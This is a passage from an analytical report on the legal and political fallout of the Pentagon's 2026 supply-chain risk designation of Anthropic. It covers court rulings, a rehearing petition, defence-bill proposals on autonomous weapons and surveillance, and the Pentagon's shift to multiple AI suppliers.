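The laws do not explain why the courts disagreed about retaliation, since both judged the same officials' conduct over the same few days. Lin had the better argument on that point, because any closed model may refuse a request during an operation, and that danger therefore does not explain why the Pentagon singled out the company that had criticised it.

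Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. The 2018 law lets a secretary act before taking those steps in urgent cases. The panel had accepted that this case was urgent, which is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's decision to keep using Claude for up to six months.

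The petition had a better chance than most. Full rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, counted three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive. He expected the full court to take Anthropic's case as well. Three successes are weak evidence of the odds without a count of similar petitions that failed. If the court agrees to rehear the case, it will normally set aside the panel's ruling, but the designation would stay in force unless the judges also suspended it.

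### What the next developer risks

A developer that refuses a contract term can lose the contract, and no court has suggested otherwise. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, it can also be excluded from any Pentagon system that a contractor builds or runs. Lin's ruling would protect it against a government-wide ban imposed as punishment, and against an order that stops contractors from buying its products for their civilian work.

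The D.C. Circuit's ruling will probably matter more in future disputes than the district court's, which other judges can ignore if it does not persuade them. Every challenge to a designation under the 2018 law goes to the D.C. Circuit, where each panel has to follow the decisions of earlier panels. A defence secretary who wanted to exclude another AI company would therefore have good reason to use the 2018 law alone.

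The rulings also protect a developer less against a designation by a more careful official. He could avoid much of what helped Anthropic before Lin by consulting the right people, recording which milder measures he had considered, and keeping his opinion of the company to himself. Without angry posts as evidence, a developer would find it much harder to prove that the government was punishing it for its views.

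Anthropic says that the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation before its planned stock-market listing. Its Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million. The estimate may be high, because Anthropic was suing over the loss, but the company probably did lose other business, since every defence contractor had to consider whether using Claude would endanger its own contracts. A start-up with one or two large customers might not survive the same treatment.

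Anthropic warned in its petition that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. This overstates the risk if it means companies of every kind, since the 2018 law is about information technology. The law poses little risk to a company that sells boots to the army, but AI developers are fully exposed.

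### A divided administration

Parts of the administration did not share the Pentagon's hostility. Lin's order records that in April, the Office of Management and Budget was reportedly preparing rules to let agencies use Mythos, while NASA and the NSA had begun to deploy it. On 17 April, Amodei had what the company called "productive and constructive" discussions at the White House.

The disagreement became public in September. Lutnick's department had cut off Anthropic's newest models in June and restored them within weeks. He told Axios, "We trust Anthropic," and said the company had done what the government asked and was "back on the right side". The next day Michael posted that Anthropic was still a designated supply-chain risk for both the Pentagon and the defence industry (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

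Both men could be right about their own departments. The Commerce Department no longer had a dispute over exports, while the designation under the 2018 law still stood after Lin's ruling. The D.C. Circuit strengthened Michael's position three weeks later. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, so reversing its decision would no longer have saved it the cost of switching.

Part of the dispute was personal and may pass more quickly than the legal questions. Curi reported that personality differences under Amodei's leadership had worsened the clash, and that Anthropic was giving another co-founder, Tom Brown, a larger role in dealing with the White House. A friendlier representative could help the company sell to civilian agencies. It could return to the Pentagon only if the department lifted the designation or a court struck it down, and it would then have to compete with models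 already installed.

### What Congress could change

Congress passes a defence authorisation act each year to set military policy. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, described the House and Senate versions for 2027 as in many ways attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, though the House was generally friendlier to industry.

The Senate Armed Services Committee included rules for autonomous weapons in the draft it finished on 10 June. Pentagon policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but has never clearly defined the phrase. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee tried to make the requirement more specific. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, stop it and take manual control. The weapon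 would also have to record how it selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses in one place.

These rules resemble Anthropic's limit on weapons that attack without human involvement, but they have a different aim. The committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It wanted people to be able to control the weapons, whereas Anthropic did not want its present models used in fully autonomous weapons. The rules would depend on good testing, and the Pentagon had proposed cutting by two-thirds the budget of the office that would do much of it.

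The draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not forbid using AI to help choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning in a separate bill.

The committee did less on domestic surveillance. Its text mostly followed a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which was less specific on the subject than other Democratic proposals. General wording would do little to address Amodei's main concern unless it covered purchased data.

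A law would still restrict the government more broadly than any developer's contract. If Congress forbids a use of AI, that use is no longer lawful, so it falls outside every contract for "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon could avoid Anthropic's limits by changing suppliers, but it could not avoid a law that way. Congress could loosen the rules only by passing another law.

Lawmakers also considered defence-bill language to stop the Pentagon from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms. This would give a developer much of the protection that the D.C. Circuit denied to Anthropic, but it would not oblige the Pentagon to keep buying from the company. Refusing terms would therefore harm the developer less, without depriving the military of any more than before.

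Senators from both parties proposed a milder measure in October. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that the bill would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. The reports could help Congress learn how the military uses these models. Because the guidance would be voluntary, the same companies and officials would still choose the limits.

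By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's was still the committee's draft (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The autonomous-weapons rules were in the Senate draft, so they had to survive negotiations with the House. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) was still a bill in early December, and none of these proposals had become law through it.

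Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, but Democrats wrote most of the proposals on military AI and could reintroduce them. The proposals would still need President Trump's signature, or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

### Several suppliers and a weaker next refusal

While Congress debated limits, the Pentagon made itself less dependent on any company that might ask for them. When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he said that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from". That was not yet true in practice on the classified networks, where only Claude was running. It had become true by the autumn, after Michael promised never again to depend on one model and the Pentagon reached agreements with eight companies.

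In the earlier example, an agency with 1,000 analysts lost 130,000 hours during a 26-week changeover. If it had instead divided the analysts equally among four approved models and one developer had withdrawn, only 250 would have had to switch. If each had lost 5 hours a week for two weeks while learning another model, the agency would have lost 2,500 hours, or about 2% as much.

A developer in that position has little to bargain with, and the Pentagon can threaten it more credibly. In February, officials who wanted to punish Anthropic still had to give themselves six months to replace its model, and the decision set back their own staff's work. With three other models already running, they could drop a supplier within days with little disruption.

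The dispute was only one cause of this policy, because the Pentagon already had contracts with four developers. But without it, Claude might have remained the only model on the classified networks for much longer. The two new agreements of late February and the eight-company list of 1 May came quickly for a department that had spent the previous seven months with one model on those networks.

The policy will last only while the Pentagon pays for it. Each model needs approved machines, tests of every new version and staff who know its weaknesses. An official under pressure to save money might keep four contracts but let three of the models become outdated. The policy also helps only when the alternatives are good enough, so a developer with a clear lead in one kind of work could still bargain, as Anthropic did over the NSA's use of Mythos.

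The table sorts the effects by how they stood in early December 2026.

| Effect | How it stood | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and user protests at OpenAI | OpenAI's contract gained a clause on purchased data | Lasting, but untested |
| Staff protests at Google | Google went ahead with its classified contract | Faded |
| President's ban on Claude at civilian agencies | The General Services Administration restored it in April, and Lin ruled for Anthropic in August | Faded |
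| Ban on contractors' ordinary business with Anthropic | Lin struck it down | Faded |
| Exclusion of Claude from Pentagon systems | In force, with a petition for rehearing filed | Lasting unless the full court intervenes |
| Protection for suppliers that criticise the government | Two courts disagreed on the same events | Undecided |
| Legal limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance | Proposed, with the defence bill unfinished | Undecided |
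| Ban on designating a company for declining terms | Proposed | Undecided |
| Split between the Pentagon and other departments | Lutnick trusted Anthropic, while Michael kept it blacklisted | Undecided |
| Several suppliers on classified networks | Eight companies had agreements, and Claude was gone | Lasting while the Pentagon funds it |
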